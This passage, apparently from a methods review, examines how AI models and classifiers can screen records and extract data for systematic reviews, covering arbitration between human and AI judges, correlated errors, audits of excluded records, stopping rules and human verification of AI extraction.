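*Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, the protocol for a planned review, requires DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each to agree with human reviewers on at least 90% of a calibration set, and with each other on at least 95%, before the main screening. In the worked example, two AIs with independent errors agree on 90.5% of records and would fail, whereas two AIs whose errors are correlated (φ = 0.6) agree on 96.2% and would pass, even though they lose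 almost three times as many studies. People will also verify the models' output, including every record that either model flags. But requiring a minimum level of agreement between the models favours correlated errors unless accuracy rises with agreement. Counting the relevant records that both models exclude would be a better test.

### Voting, debate and AI adjudicators

A team might prefer to have AI systems resolve their disagreements without a person. *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) tested three ways to do this on 28 medical reviews with 66,622 records. GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded, answered a question about each eligibility criterion, and software turned the answers into scores that ranked the records. In voting, the software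 averaged the three models' scores. In debate, each model received the others' answers and reasons and could change its own. In adjudication, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, received all three answers and either gave a verdict or graded them.

The table shows how much work each method could save. This is the share of records that a team could leave unread and still find 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% that reading in random order would save.

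| Method | Diagnostic test reviews | Treatment reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Voting | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Best model after debate | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Voting after debate | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Adjudicator gives a verdict | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Adjudicator grades the answers | 0.59 | 0.53 |

These savings are theoretical, because a team learns where the 95% point was only after finding the relevant studies, but they are still useful for comparing methods. Debate greatly helped Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model, but it also made the three models' rankings more similar. Voting after debate therefore did worse than voting on the original answers, especially in the diagnostic reviews.

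The same convergence would weaken human arbitration. If two models exchange messages until they agree, the record no longer goes to the arbiter, even if the agreed answer is wrong. A team that wants to use the models' disagreements should save each model's answer before any exchange.

The AI adjudicator did no better than voting on this measure and cost more than 14 times as much. Of the three models, it most often picked Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is from the same model family as the adjudicator, as the best. Akinseloyin and colleagues see a possible bias, but Flash was also the strongest single model overall, so the adjudicator's choices may have been right.

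### AI as the second data extractor

Arbitration can catch errors that both judges make in data extraction, which it cannot do in screening. A screening decision has only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong always agree, and the item never reaches the arbiter. An extracted number can be wrong in many ways. If two extractors independently misread a table, they will usually write down different numbers, and the mismatch sends the item to the arbiter. The arbiter then has to go back to the article, because both answers are wrong. Arbitration still misses errors when both extractors record the same wrong value or overlook the same result, for example when a badly labelled table leads both to copy a standard error as a standard deviation.

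The review article *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a test with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. On their own, the models extracted about 80% of items correctly. Where they agreed, 94% of items were correct, and the share of invented answers fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%, because two models rarely invent the same value. An arbiter who reads only disagreements would miss the 6% of agreed items that were wrong.

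Two models may make the same mistake more often than the number of possible mistakes suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on benchmark questions and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. Replacing both models with better ones should reduce the total number of errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may never reach an arbiter because the models agree on them.

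Most tests of human-AI pairs for data extraction have measured the AI alone. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, compared ChatGPT and Elicit, a commercial research tool, with human double extraction on 30 articles from three reviews. Elicit found 92% of the data and ChatGPT 89%. Both did well on standard items such as study design and participant characteristics, but found only 77% and 80% of the variables specific to each review. About 4% of the data points contained invented information. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports similar figures, with 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers and errors in 5.2% of the model's data.

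Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that the AI replace the second extractor, and that the second person instead reconcile the AI's answers with the first extractor's. This is human arbitration, and error rates of this size seem compatible with it, because a careful first extractor would disagree with most of the AI's mistakes. Their study did not measure how accurate the reconciled data would be.

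### Does independence make arbitration safe?

The argument for arbitration is that two judges will rarely make the same mistake if they cannot see each other's answers and err for different reasons, and that a competent arbiter will resolve their disagreements. However, the judges may still make the same mistakes, and the arbiter may choose the wrong answer.

Hiding the answers is the easiest part to arrange, and hiding from the arbiter which vote came from the AI limits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. But the judgements can become dependent before screening begins. A team that revises its prompt until the AI reproduces its own test decisions, as the *Using full agreement* team did 22 times, may also train the AI to reproduce the team's mistakes. Training a model on the reviewers' decisions carries the same risk. When several models receive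 the same prompt, a badly written criterion can cause errors in all of them. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of time pressure in software development in which a paper needed to meet only one of two criteria, but the models sometimes required both. When the researchers had the models judge each criterion separately and combined the answers with ordinary code, they found four relevant papers that the original prompt had missed.

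A person and an AI seem more likely than two AIs to err for different reasons. Mäntylä and colleagues examined disagreements between people and models across six software engineering reviews with more than 1,000 papers, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. In the review on time pressure, both human screeners missed a paper mainly about time pressure and improvisation, and both models found it. The people kept another paper because its abstract mentioned time pressure in a single vague sentence, but both models rejected it. An arbiter would have seen both papers because the people and models disagreed about them.

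People and AI systems still find some of the same abstracts difficult, such as those that leave out the relevant facts, but this alone need not make their errors strongly correlated. Suppose a quarter of the relevant abstracts in the worked example are hard, and that the human misses 25% of those and 5% of the others, while the AI misses 17% and 1%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%. If they err independently within each group, they jointly miss 2.2 studies instead of one, and φ is only about 0.09. A φ of 0.3 would need a larger difference between easy and hard abstracts, or a tendency for both to misread abstracts in the same way.

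Two AIs often misread papers in the same way. In a review of AI for software testing, both models kept several papers about testing AI, although the criteria explicitly distinguished the two topics. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend running several models because only one model made some of the mistakes, but they warn that models can learn the same misconceptions from their training data.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with seven older ones on a sample from 24 reviews. Stronger models have come out since. Chance-corrected agreement between the models averaged 0.83, but much of that agreement probably comes from easy exclusions, so it does not estimate φ. Individual models missed between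 36% and 67% of the relevant papers overall. The share missed, averaged across models, varied more between reviews, from none in one to 91% in another. Some of the criteria were impossible for any model to judge from a title and abstract. If two models each miss 91% of the relevant papers in a review, both must miss the same 82% or more of those papers, whatever the correlation between their errors.

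The arbiter's competence has been studied less than any other part of the argument. The worked example gives the arbiter the same error rates as any other screener, which is optimistic because disputed records are harder than average. In *Using full agreement*, the reviewer who screened the 396 leftover records disagreed with the models' majority on 30% of them. In *From Sentiment Classification*, one author judged the abstracts on which two models had disagreed, along with other uncertain ones, and a second author labelled an overlapping sample. They agreed on 36 of 51 records. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement, was 0.11.

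If those two people were equally reliable and erred independently, each was wrong on about 18% of the records. An arbiter who missed relevant studies at that rate would raise the human-AI pair's losses in the worked example from 3.8 studies to 6, even if the first two judges' errors were uncorrelated. At a miss rate of about 32%, the pair would lose ten studies, as many as the AI alone. At higher rates, the review would include fewer relevant studies than the AI found alone, even though the reviewer and arbiter would have made nearly 11,000 decisions between them.

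A team can avoid the arbiter's wrong exclusions by keeping every record that either judge votes to include. The human-AI pair with independent errors would then lose one study instead of 3.8, but the team would have to read about 1,155 full texts instead of 267. Under a milder rule, the arbiter excludes a disputed record only when the abstract clearly fails a criterion. Neither rule recovers studies that both judges excluded. To find those, someone would have to re-read the records that both judges excluded.

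## Human monitoring: the AI decides and people audit

In human monitoring, people check the AI's decisions afterwards. They can read a random sample of the exclusions, read the cases where the AI was least certain, or track summary figures such as its recall on records with known answers.

In the worked example, an AI working alone keeps 680 records, 190 of them relevant. It excludes 9,320, of which 10 are relevant. Monitoring improves on this only if people find some of those 10 records, or if their checks would reveal that an AI had missed far more.

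### Auditing a random sample of exclusions

Suppose a person re-reads 500 of the 9,320 exclusions, which takes a little over four hours. Each of the 10 missed studies has a 5.4% chance of being in the sample, so the sample will contain about half a missed study on average. The chance that it contains none is about (1 − 500/9,320)¹⁰, or 58%.

An audit of this size therefore corrects very little, and it gives only a rough estimate of the AI's recall. If the exclusions contained 54 relevant records, a sample of 500 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time, so by convention 54 is the upper limit on missed records when the auditor finds none. At that limit, the AI would have kept 190 of 244 relevant records, a recall of 78%. If the auditor finds one relevant record, the limit rises to about 86 missed records.

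A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. If a sample of n records contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. For a sample of 500, that limit is 0.6%, which would be about 56 errors in 9,320 records.

To show that recall is at least 95%, auditors have to rule out 11 or more missed studies. To do that, they must read a sample of roughly 2,200 records, which takes more than 18 hours, and find no missed studies in it. An AI with a recall of exactly 95% would fail this test 93% of the time, because the sample would include at least one of its 10 missed studies. An AI that had missed only two studies would still fail 42% of the time.

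These figures assume that the sample is random and that the auditor recognises every relevant record in it. If the auditor were only as accurate as the example's human screener, whose recall is 0.90, the upper limit after a clean audit of 500 records would rise from 54 to about 60. It could be higher still, because a person may misjudge the same records as the AI. This auditor would also wrongly flag about 25 irrelevant records, adding two hours of full-text reading. Auditors who know that the AI excluded every record in the sample may also expect to find nothing, so it helps to mix in records that the AI kept and hide its decisions.

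### Why rare relevant records make audits expensive

An error rate among exclusions is hard to interpret without the number of relevant records. In the worked example, 95% recall leaves 10 relevant records among 9,320 exclusions, about one in 930. An auditor has to read many records to rule out a slightly higher rate. The table repeats the calculation for searches with fewer and more relevant records, keeping the AI's recall and specificity at 0.95. The last row uses 26%, the share of relevant abstracts in the review that Kuang and colleagues screened.

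| Relevant records in 10,000 | Records the AI excludes | Misses that 95% recall allows | Clean sample needed | Share of exclusions re-read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,482 | 1 | 7,360 | 78% |
| 200 | 9,320 | 10 | 2,220 | 24% |
| 2,600 | 7,160 | 130 | 160 | 2% |

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on using language models to decide whether software behaves correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 records and kept 178. Mughal and Bilal then independently read all 178 and a random 207 of the 2,067 exclusions, without seeing the model's decisions. They judged 115 of these records relevant, and the model had kept 114 of them.

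Mughal and Bilal report a recall of 99.1% on the records they read, but they read everything the model kept and only a tenth of what it excluded. Scaling up the single miss they found in that tenth gives about 10 missed records overall and a recall of about 92%. They calculate that the exclusions nobody re-read could contain between 0 and about 50 more, which puts recall between 69% and 99%. The audit was careful, with two blinded readers, but it could not show whether the model was an excellent screener or a poor one.

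Smaller audits of larger sets of exclusions are even less informative. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), the author re-read 50 of 131,525 excluded abstracts and found none eligible. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%, which would mean more than 7,000 missed papers. The author does not use the result to estimate the overall error rate.

Where relevant records are common, an audit can find many mistakes and still support a high estimate of recall. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 exclusions. Seven were eligible, and the estimated error rate after weighting the sample was 4.5%, about nine times the rate Mughal and Bilal observed. But the review had already included more than 1,500 papers, so even with roughly 21 probably still missed, its estimated recall was 98.6%, with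 a margin of error from 97.5% to 99.8%.

Auditing data extraction also takes little work, because a small sample is usually enough to reveal frequent errors. If an AI gets 5% of extracted values wrong, a random sample of 100 values will contain five errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1%.

### Referring uncertain cases to people

Auditors would find more errors if they read the exclusions most likely to be wrong. Many tools have the AI give a confidence score with each decision and refer low-scoring records to a person. This works only if the AI gives lower scores when it is wrong.

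Suppose the AI in the worked example gives 300 of its exclusions a confidence of 98% and all the others a higher score. If its confidence is calibrated, meaning that the scores match how often it is right, about six of the 300 are relevant. A person can read all 300 in two and a half hours and, with a recall of 0.90, find about five of the relevant ones. The random audit took four hours to find an average of half a relevant study.

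The other four missed studies are among the 9,020 exclusions that nobody reads. If the AI is overconfident about the records it wrongly excludes, most of the 10 missed studies could be there. The confidence scores also have to separate likely mistakes from the rest, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. An AI that gave every exclusion a confidence of 99.9% would be almost perfectly calibrated, since about 0.1% of its exclusions are wrong, but people couldn't use its scores to choose which records to read.

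*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on two reviews. OLIVER is Godhwani and Benrimoh's open-source screening tool. In one review, 63 of 821 abstracts led to included studies, and in the other, 71 of 7,741 did. They ran eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, all since overtaken by newer ones. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on 100 records and it is right on 70, the gap is 0.2.

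Single models had calibration errors between 0.38 and 0.79 when judged against the final lists of included studies. Godhwani and Benrimoh paired models so that the second saw the first one's decision and confidence before giving its own, and averaged the two scores. This reduced the error to between 0.14 and 0.27. The pairs found at least 95% of the included studies in the smaller review, but between 21% and 55% in the larger one, depending on the pair and the method of combining votes.

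Better calibration therefore did not mean better screening. The study also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.08 in the larger review. A program that excluded every record with complete confidence would have found no relevant records but scored 0.009, because fewer than 1% of the records were relevant.

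The single-model figures are also hard to interpret. Claude Haiku's decisions in the larger review were 95% accurate, yet its calibration error was 0.70. Both figures can be right only if its average stated confidence was about 35% or lower, but language models tend to be overconfident. The analysis may have compared confidence with whether a record was relevant, not whether the decision was right. If so, the results provide little evidence about how well referral would work.

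An older study shows which mistakes referral is likely to catch. Disher, Janoudi and Rada (2024), in *Agentic AI for Streamlining Title and Abstract Screening*, reanalysed 3,796 decisions by a tool called Loon Lens, taken from an earlier validation study that two of them had co-written. The tool is now two years old, so its accuracy is mainly of historical interest. Decisions with low or medium confidence made up 5.1% of the total and 60.6% of the errors. If people had read those 194 records, they would have corrected 102 wrong inclusions and one wrong exclusion. The published figures imply that the tool made only three wrong exclusions, two of them with high confidence. Referral would therefore have raised precision from 63% to 81% but barely changed recall.

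Teams can use a model's confidence ratings to direct an audit without trusting the ratings completely. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on the heat that human activity releases in cities, first reran the same language model with the same rules on 2,497 records it had rejected, and recovered 25 relevant papers. The researchers then sampled 90 of the remaining high-confidence rejections and 60 of the medium-confidence ones. Nine records looked promising enough to check in full, but none was relevant. The researchers still went through the rest of the medium-confidence group and found 12 relevant papers that the sample had missed.

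There are other possible signals besides the model's own confidence. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) estimates uncertainty with a separate classifier built for that purpose. Disagreement between models can also serve as a flag, but, as in arbitration, it misses errors on which the models agree.

Uncertainty alone, however, is a poor guide to where people should spend their time. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out which parts of a decision to refer to a person when human time is limited. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person is how much human judgements still vary once the AI's answer is known, multiplied by how strongly that variation affects the final outcome. If an AI is always too generous by the same amount, a team can correct for it without referring the judgement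 to a person.

A test of the rule used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Asking people about three of ten aspects of a paper predicted its overall score almost as well as asking about all ten, while rules based only on importance or only on disagreement did much worse. The test was indirect because the "human" answers came from an AI that read old reviews. In screening, the same logic favours referring uncertain exclusions to a person over uncertain inclusions, since someone will read the full text of an inclusion anyway.

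### Tracking overall performance

Some teams don't check individual live decisions. They test the AI on records with known answers before it starts, then track figures such as the share of records it keeps or how often people overturn its decisions. The test results apply to the live work only if the test records resemble the live ones, include enough relevant records, and weren't used to improve the prompt.

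An audit usually needs more relevant records than a review team has. An evaluation guide from DESTINY, a project on AI in evidence synthesis, explains the calculation. If an AI gets 8 of 10 relevant cases right, its true recall could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. It would have to get all of nearly 40 relevant cases right before the 95% interval excluded a recall of 90%. By the same formula, it would have to get 72 out of 72 right to show a recall above 95%. At the worked example's rate of 2% relevant records, a team would have to screen about 3,600 records by hand to find 72 relevant ones.

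Repeating the test weakens it. An AI with a true recall of 90% has a 2% chance of passing a test that requires it to keep all 36 relevant records. If the team revises the prompt and retests on new records after each failure, up to five tests in total, and recall stays at 90%, the chance of passing at least once rises to 11%. DESTINY recommends developing the prompt on small batches, checking it on a new batch each time, and keeping a final test set that has not been used for any decision about the prompt.

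A high average recall can also hide low recall in some reviews. Covidence withheld a screening feature that averaged 98% recall because its recall fell to 66% in some reviews. Recall can also vary within a review. In the larger OLIVER review, one pair of models missed 25 of the 47 included studies published before 2010 and 7 of the 22 published between 2010 and 2020. Godhwani and Benrimoh suggest that shorter abstracts were partly responsible. A team that breaks its figures down by publication date and abstract length can see where to audit more heavily.

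A test result also applies only to the model, prompt and criteria that the team tested. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that logs the time and all three of these for every screening run. If any of the three changes partway through a review, the team can use the log to identify which decisions the old test no longer covers. This tracking is useful only if someone has the authority to stop the AI and re-screen those records.

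### Priority screening and stopping rules

Active learning, often called priority screening, can also exclude records that nobody has read. People judge the records the software ranks highest, and when they stop, the remaining records are excluded.

The ranking saves work only if the team knows when to stop, but the team cannot know how many relevant records remain. Many teams stop after a fixed run of irrelevant records, such as 50. If reviewers have found 190 relevant records and 100 more remain among 7,000 unread records, recall so far is 66%. Even if they read the remainder in random order, there is about a 49% chance that the next 50 records would all be irrelevant and they would stop.

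A statistical rule instead uses the probability that such a run would occur if the team had missed its target. If the target is 95%, the team has missed it only if at least 11 relevant records remain. With 11 among 7,000, a run of 50 irrelevant records would occur 92% of the time, so it is no evidence that the target has been met. The run would have to reach about 1,670 records before its probability fell below 5%. The arithmetic is the same as for the random audit, with the run of irrelevant records in place of the clean sample.

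The calculation treats the latest records as a random sample from the queue. This is normally cautious, because a ranked batch should contain more relevant records than a random one, but it could fail if the software ranks an unusual group of relevant studies at the bottom. A team can avoid this assumption by drawing its final batch at random.

*Computer‑assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well‑evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller‑Hansen and colleagues, 2024) argues that an acceptable stopping rule must set a target recall, give a confidence level for having reached it, and need no settings that depend on how the screening will turn out. Stopping after a fixed number of consecutive exclusions fails on all three counts, since the right number depends on the review. The paper cites an evaluation in which stopping after 50 consecutive exclusions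 gave a recall of 53% or lower in the worst 5% of runs. The most common saving in work was zero, so the rule often gave no benefit even when it was safe.

*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of records that people had already screened in full. The sets averaged 3,600 records, about 5% of them relevant. The researchers simulated 223 screening runs, each starting with 500 random records and then following a repeatedly updated ranking. They applied each method to these runs with a range of settings. The table shows six of the methods, with a recall target of 95% for those that accept one. Extra reading is the share of the remaining records that reviewers read after reaching the target.

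| Stopping method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall at stopping | Middle 80% of runs | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed run of irrelevant records | no target | 34% | 0–100% | – |
| Run set as a share of all records | no target | 35% | 0–100% | – |
| Point where new finds level off | no target | 90% | 36–100% | – |
| Projection from the first random sample | 51% | 89% | 70–100% | 14% |
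| Ranking scores with a margin of error (QUANT_CI) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Statistical test of the target (CMH) | 0% | 100% | 99–100% | 34% |

CMH, the kind of test described above, was the only method that never stopped too early at any of the four targets tried. QUANT_CI came close, but in about half of the simulations it either never stopped or stopped only near the end. The simple rules mostly failed because relevant records tended to appear in clusters in the rankings, and the long stretches without relevant records between clusters triggered the rules too early.

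The 34% for fixed runs is an average over many run lengths, so a team that waits for a long run should do better. But the researchers found no rule of thumb for choosing the length. They also left out sets with fewer than 1,000 records and most sets in which under 1% of records were relevant, so CMH's perfect results may not extend to small reviews or those with a low proportion of relevant records. One of the researchers co-invented CMH, although the code and simulation data are public.

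CMH's safety requires a good deal of extra reading. In the median run, a perfect rule aiming for 99% recall could have stopped after 49% of the records. On average, CMH required reading another 37% of the records that remained at that point, which suggests that it typically saves about a third of the reading instead of half.

Practice has been slow to change. Only one of the major screening platforms that Repke and colleagues name has a built-in statistical stopping rule. PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, offers free tools that calculate CMH for users of other platforms. *The SAFE procedure* (Boetje and van de Schoot, 2024) proposes combining several simple checks, but Repke and colleagues did not test the combination. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (August 2026) adopted two of those checks: a minimum share of records screened and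 a run of irrelevant records.

Language models may make the queue unnecessary, since they can score every record before anyone has labelled one. In the tool that *TiAb Review Plugin* describes, the model gives each record a probability of inclusion and a person sets the cut-off. People still need to audit the records below the cut-off, even though a person set it. DESTINY lists as open questions whether ranking with a stopping rule still suits language models and what would replace it.

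### The classifier for randomised trials

The best evidence for letting an AI exclude records without a person reading them comes from a much older technology. Most Cochrane reviews accept only randomised trials, but according to *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews*, often only 7% of the results from a search for trials are real trials. Cochrane therefore uses a classifier to discard records that are unlikely to report one. The classifier uses support vector machines, a simple form of machine learning, to assess each record from the words and short phrases in its title and abstract.

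Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, describe how they built and tested the classifier on three separate collections. They trained it on 280,620 records that volunteers on Cochrane Crowd had labelled. They then used 49,025 older records, which specialists had checked against the full articles, to find the cut-off score that kept 99% of the trials. Finally, they ran the classifier on 44,007 studies already included in Cochrane reviews, and it kept 43,783, a recall of 99.5%. The 224 missed studies were spread over 178 of the 4,296 reviews, and older trials were much more likely to be missed.

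That recall depends on sending records with a title under 15 characters or an abstract under 400 characters to volunteers instead of the classifier. Recall fell to 93.8% when the researchers ran the classifier on every record. This selective referral needs no confidence score, because text length identifies in advance which records to refer.

In 2018 the classifier removed 185,039 of the 449,480 records that entered Cochrane's system, or 41%, before any volunteer saw them. If it removed the same share in the worked example, and the review accepted only trials, each reviewer would read about 4,100 fewer abstracts and save 34 hours. The review would lose about one of its 200 relevant studies. People would still have to decide which of the remaining records met the other criteria.

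Moberg and Gornitzki (2025), in *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*, repeated the test at a Swedish government agency, using 1,103 trials from the agency's own reports. The classifier, as built into Covidence, found all but four, none of which mentioned a trial design in its title or abstract.

Search filters, the fixed lists of terms that librarians add to a database query to pick out trials, found 98.7% and 98.5% of the trials, slightly fewer than the classifier. But the classifier left reviewers an average of 34% more records to read in three test cases. Using both together cut the reading by more than half in two of the three cases, compared with the filters alone, and lowered the share of trials found to between 98.3% and 98.5%. Filters also exclude records without anyone reading them, and reviewers have accepted this for years,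 so the classifier changes the method more than the principle.

It still needs some monitoring. Moberg and Gornitzki noticed that one export format put stray characters into some abstracts and slightly reduced recall. Thomas and colleagues trained it almost entirely on English records, so its results may not hold for other languages.

Several things make this task easier than judging eligibility. Whether a study is a randomised trial doesn't depend on the review, so labels from thousands of reviews can train and test one classifier. Trial reports also use standard words, and reporting guidelines now call for "randomised" in the title. With 44,007 known cases, the margin of error on recall is about a tenth of a percentage point, which no single review could achieve. Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues applied the same approach to another question with a fixed answer, whether a record reports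 research on COVID-19, in *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* (2022).

Eligibility criteria change with every review, and a new review starts with no labelled records of its own. In the weight-loss review, 88 records passed abstract screening. If an AI had kept all 88, that would have been just enough to show recall above 95%, but the reviewers had to screen all 3,687 abstracts to find those records.

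## Human-AI collaboration: people decide with the AI's answer in view

A review team can rarely show in advance that an AI is accurate enough to decide alone. Human-AI collaboration doesn't require this, because a person sees and decides every item. People correct more of the AI's mistakes when they check its answers carefully, even though those answers are usually right, and when the source contains something to check them against.

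### The working sequence in data extraction

Data extraction suits this configuration best because the article usually contains the right answer. Suppose a team wants the number of wound infections in a trial of weight loss before knee replacement. The AI reads the full article and proposes "6 of 75" and shows the sentence or table cell that contains it. The reviewer opens the article at that point and checks that the number is there and belongs to the right treatment group, outcome and time point. She then accepts, edits or rejects it. This saves time mainly because finding a number in a long article takes longer than checking it.

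On the *EviStreams* platform, two reviewers decide on the values for each article, seeing the AI's answers but not each other's. The platform keeps a good record of the AI's value, both reviewers' entries and the final decision. But a reviewer who changes a value also attaches a new supporting quotation, so correcting a value is more work than accepting it. Because both reviewers start from the same AI answer, they may also miss the same errors. If each misses half of the AI's errors, a quarter get past both when the misses are independent, but as many as half do when both reviewers accept the same plausible wrong answers.

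AutoLit, a review tool from the company Nested Knowledge, has a "Recommend" mode that holds some of the AI's extractions for a person to review. It also has an "Apply" mode that enters them in the data immediately, which ends the collaboration. In *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*, Kallmes, Thurnham and colleagues (2025), who all work for the company, advise using "Recommend" for systematic reviews and suggest that "Apply" may be enough for rapid ones.

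### Accuracy and time against human-only extraction

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative comparison, which ran inside six systematic reviews while they were under way. Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, while people working without AI extracted the same data. The comparison covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies, and the adjudicators did not know which process had produced which answer. In the table, recall is the share of the available data that a process extracted correctly, and precision is the share of its extracted values that were correct.

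| | AI extraction, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Incorrect elements | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

With about 148 elements per study, these rates mean roughly 13 errors per study with AI and 16 without, including about four major errors in each case. The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed data were the most common error in both processes, which fits the very high precision and lower recall.

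The advantage in accuracy is small, and its margin of error is probably too narrow. The published intervals match a calculation that treats all 9,341 elements as independent, but errors tend to cluster within a study or a review. The reference standard in the preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* was "enhanced human data extraction", so it may contain human mistakes too. The two processes disagreed on 22.8% of elements, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so some disagreements must have been between two acceptable answers.

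These figures describe the finished data and do not show how much the verifiers contributed. A final error rate of 9% could come from an AI that got 10% of elements wrong and a verifier who caught 10% of the errors, or from an AI that got 30% wrong and a verifier who caught 70% of them. This matters for teams using newer models, because Gartlehner and colleagues tested Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all long since superseded. A better AI should leave fewer errors to catch, but it could also make verifiers less attentive.

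Checking already takes most of the time in AI-assisted extraction. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, another test of an older model, extraction took 4.5 minutes per article with the AI alone, 64.5 minutes with human verification and about 240 minutes by hand. The hour of checking covered 106 variables, or about 34 seconds for each. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports under 14 minutes per study including human review, 22 minutes less than human extraction, with the AI's part taking 27 seconds. A faster model would save little time in either case, so further savings would have to come from making the checks easier or less thorough.

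AI assistance also saved time in a controlled experiment on a related task, extracting information from trial protocols. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators each worked on two protocols, starting with an AI-filled spreadsheet for one and an empty spreadsheet for the other.

Researchers have only begun to compare AI-assisted data extraction with human double extraction in randomised trials. Human double extraction is an imperfect benchmark, since many errors remained after double-checking in the randomised trial reported in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Several of the same researchers have designed a trial that includes AI, which is described in *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*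 (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It assigns one participant to AI extraction for every two assigned to human double extraction, and those in the AI group verify the AI's output themselves. All participants extract group sizes and numbers of events from ten trials, chosen from a database of known extraction errors in sleep medicine. The researchers planned to publish the results in 2026.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan for a larger comparison using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One pair of people will extract and verify data from 100 trials, while a second pair will prompt the AI and verify its output. A blinded adjudicator will settle the differences. The trial reports are a random sample, but the protocol describes no random assignment of people, so one pair may be better than the other. The adjudicator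 will check only the elements on which the two pairs disagree, so the comparison will miss any mistake that both pairs make in the same way.

Elicit reports that the AI tool it sells matched experienced human reviewers in a randomised trial covering 5,100 data points, with invented information in 1.0% of them. This result covers only the AI's own output and doesn't measure how many data points the tool missed or how well a person would do when checking its work.

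### Which mistakes the reviewer has to find

Invented values are now a small share of AI errors. The *EviStreams* evaluation tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on data from published reviews, and an expert classified 1,003 discrepancies from a sample that deliberately included the hardest fields. About two-thirds came from the reference data, unclear conventions or the scoring. Of the roughly 300 that were AI errors, 138 were omissions, and in another 160 the model put information in the wrong context, such as another treatment group, time point or denominator.

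A reviewer can tell that a supporting quotation was taken out of context only by reading the text around it. For example, "6 of 75" may appear in the article exactly as quoted but refer to the control group. Omissions are harder to find because they come with no quotation to check. If the AI marks a field "not reported", the reviewer has to search the whole article to confirm it, which is the work the AI was meant to save. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, an account of a two-year research programme, reports that AI extraction was less complete for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. A reviewer who checks only the filled fields could therefore approve a dataset in which every number is right but non-significant results are missing, which could distort the evidence.

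Fields that require interpretation cause a different kind of error. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4, now an old model, with manual extraction on 120 items from five studies of infusion pumps. The two agreed on every study-design item but on only 60% of items about interventions, outcomes and findings. Of the 21 discrepancies, 13 were misclassifications and two were fabrications. Schroeder and colleagues saw a similar pattern in education research. With generous scoring, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human coders on 85% of explicitly stated facts but on 70% of items it had to fit into the team's own categories. If an article describes a character that "guides and encourages" pupils, the reviewer can find the quotation immediately but must still decide whether the character counts as a tutor or a motivator.

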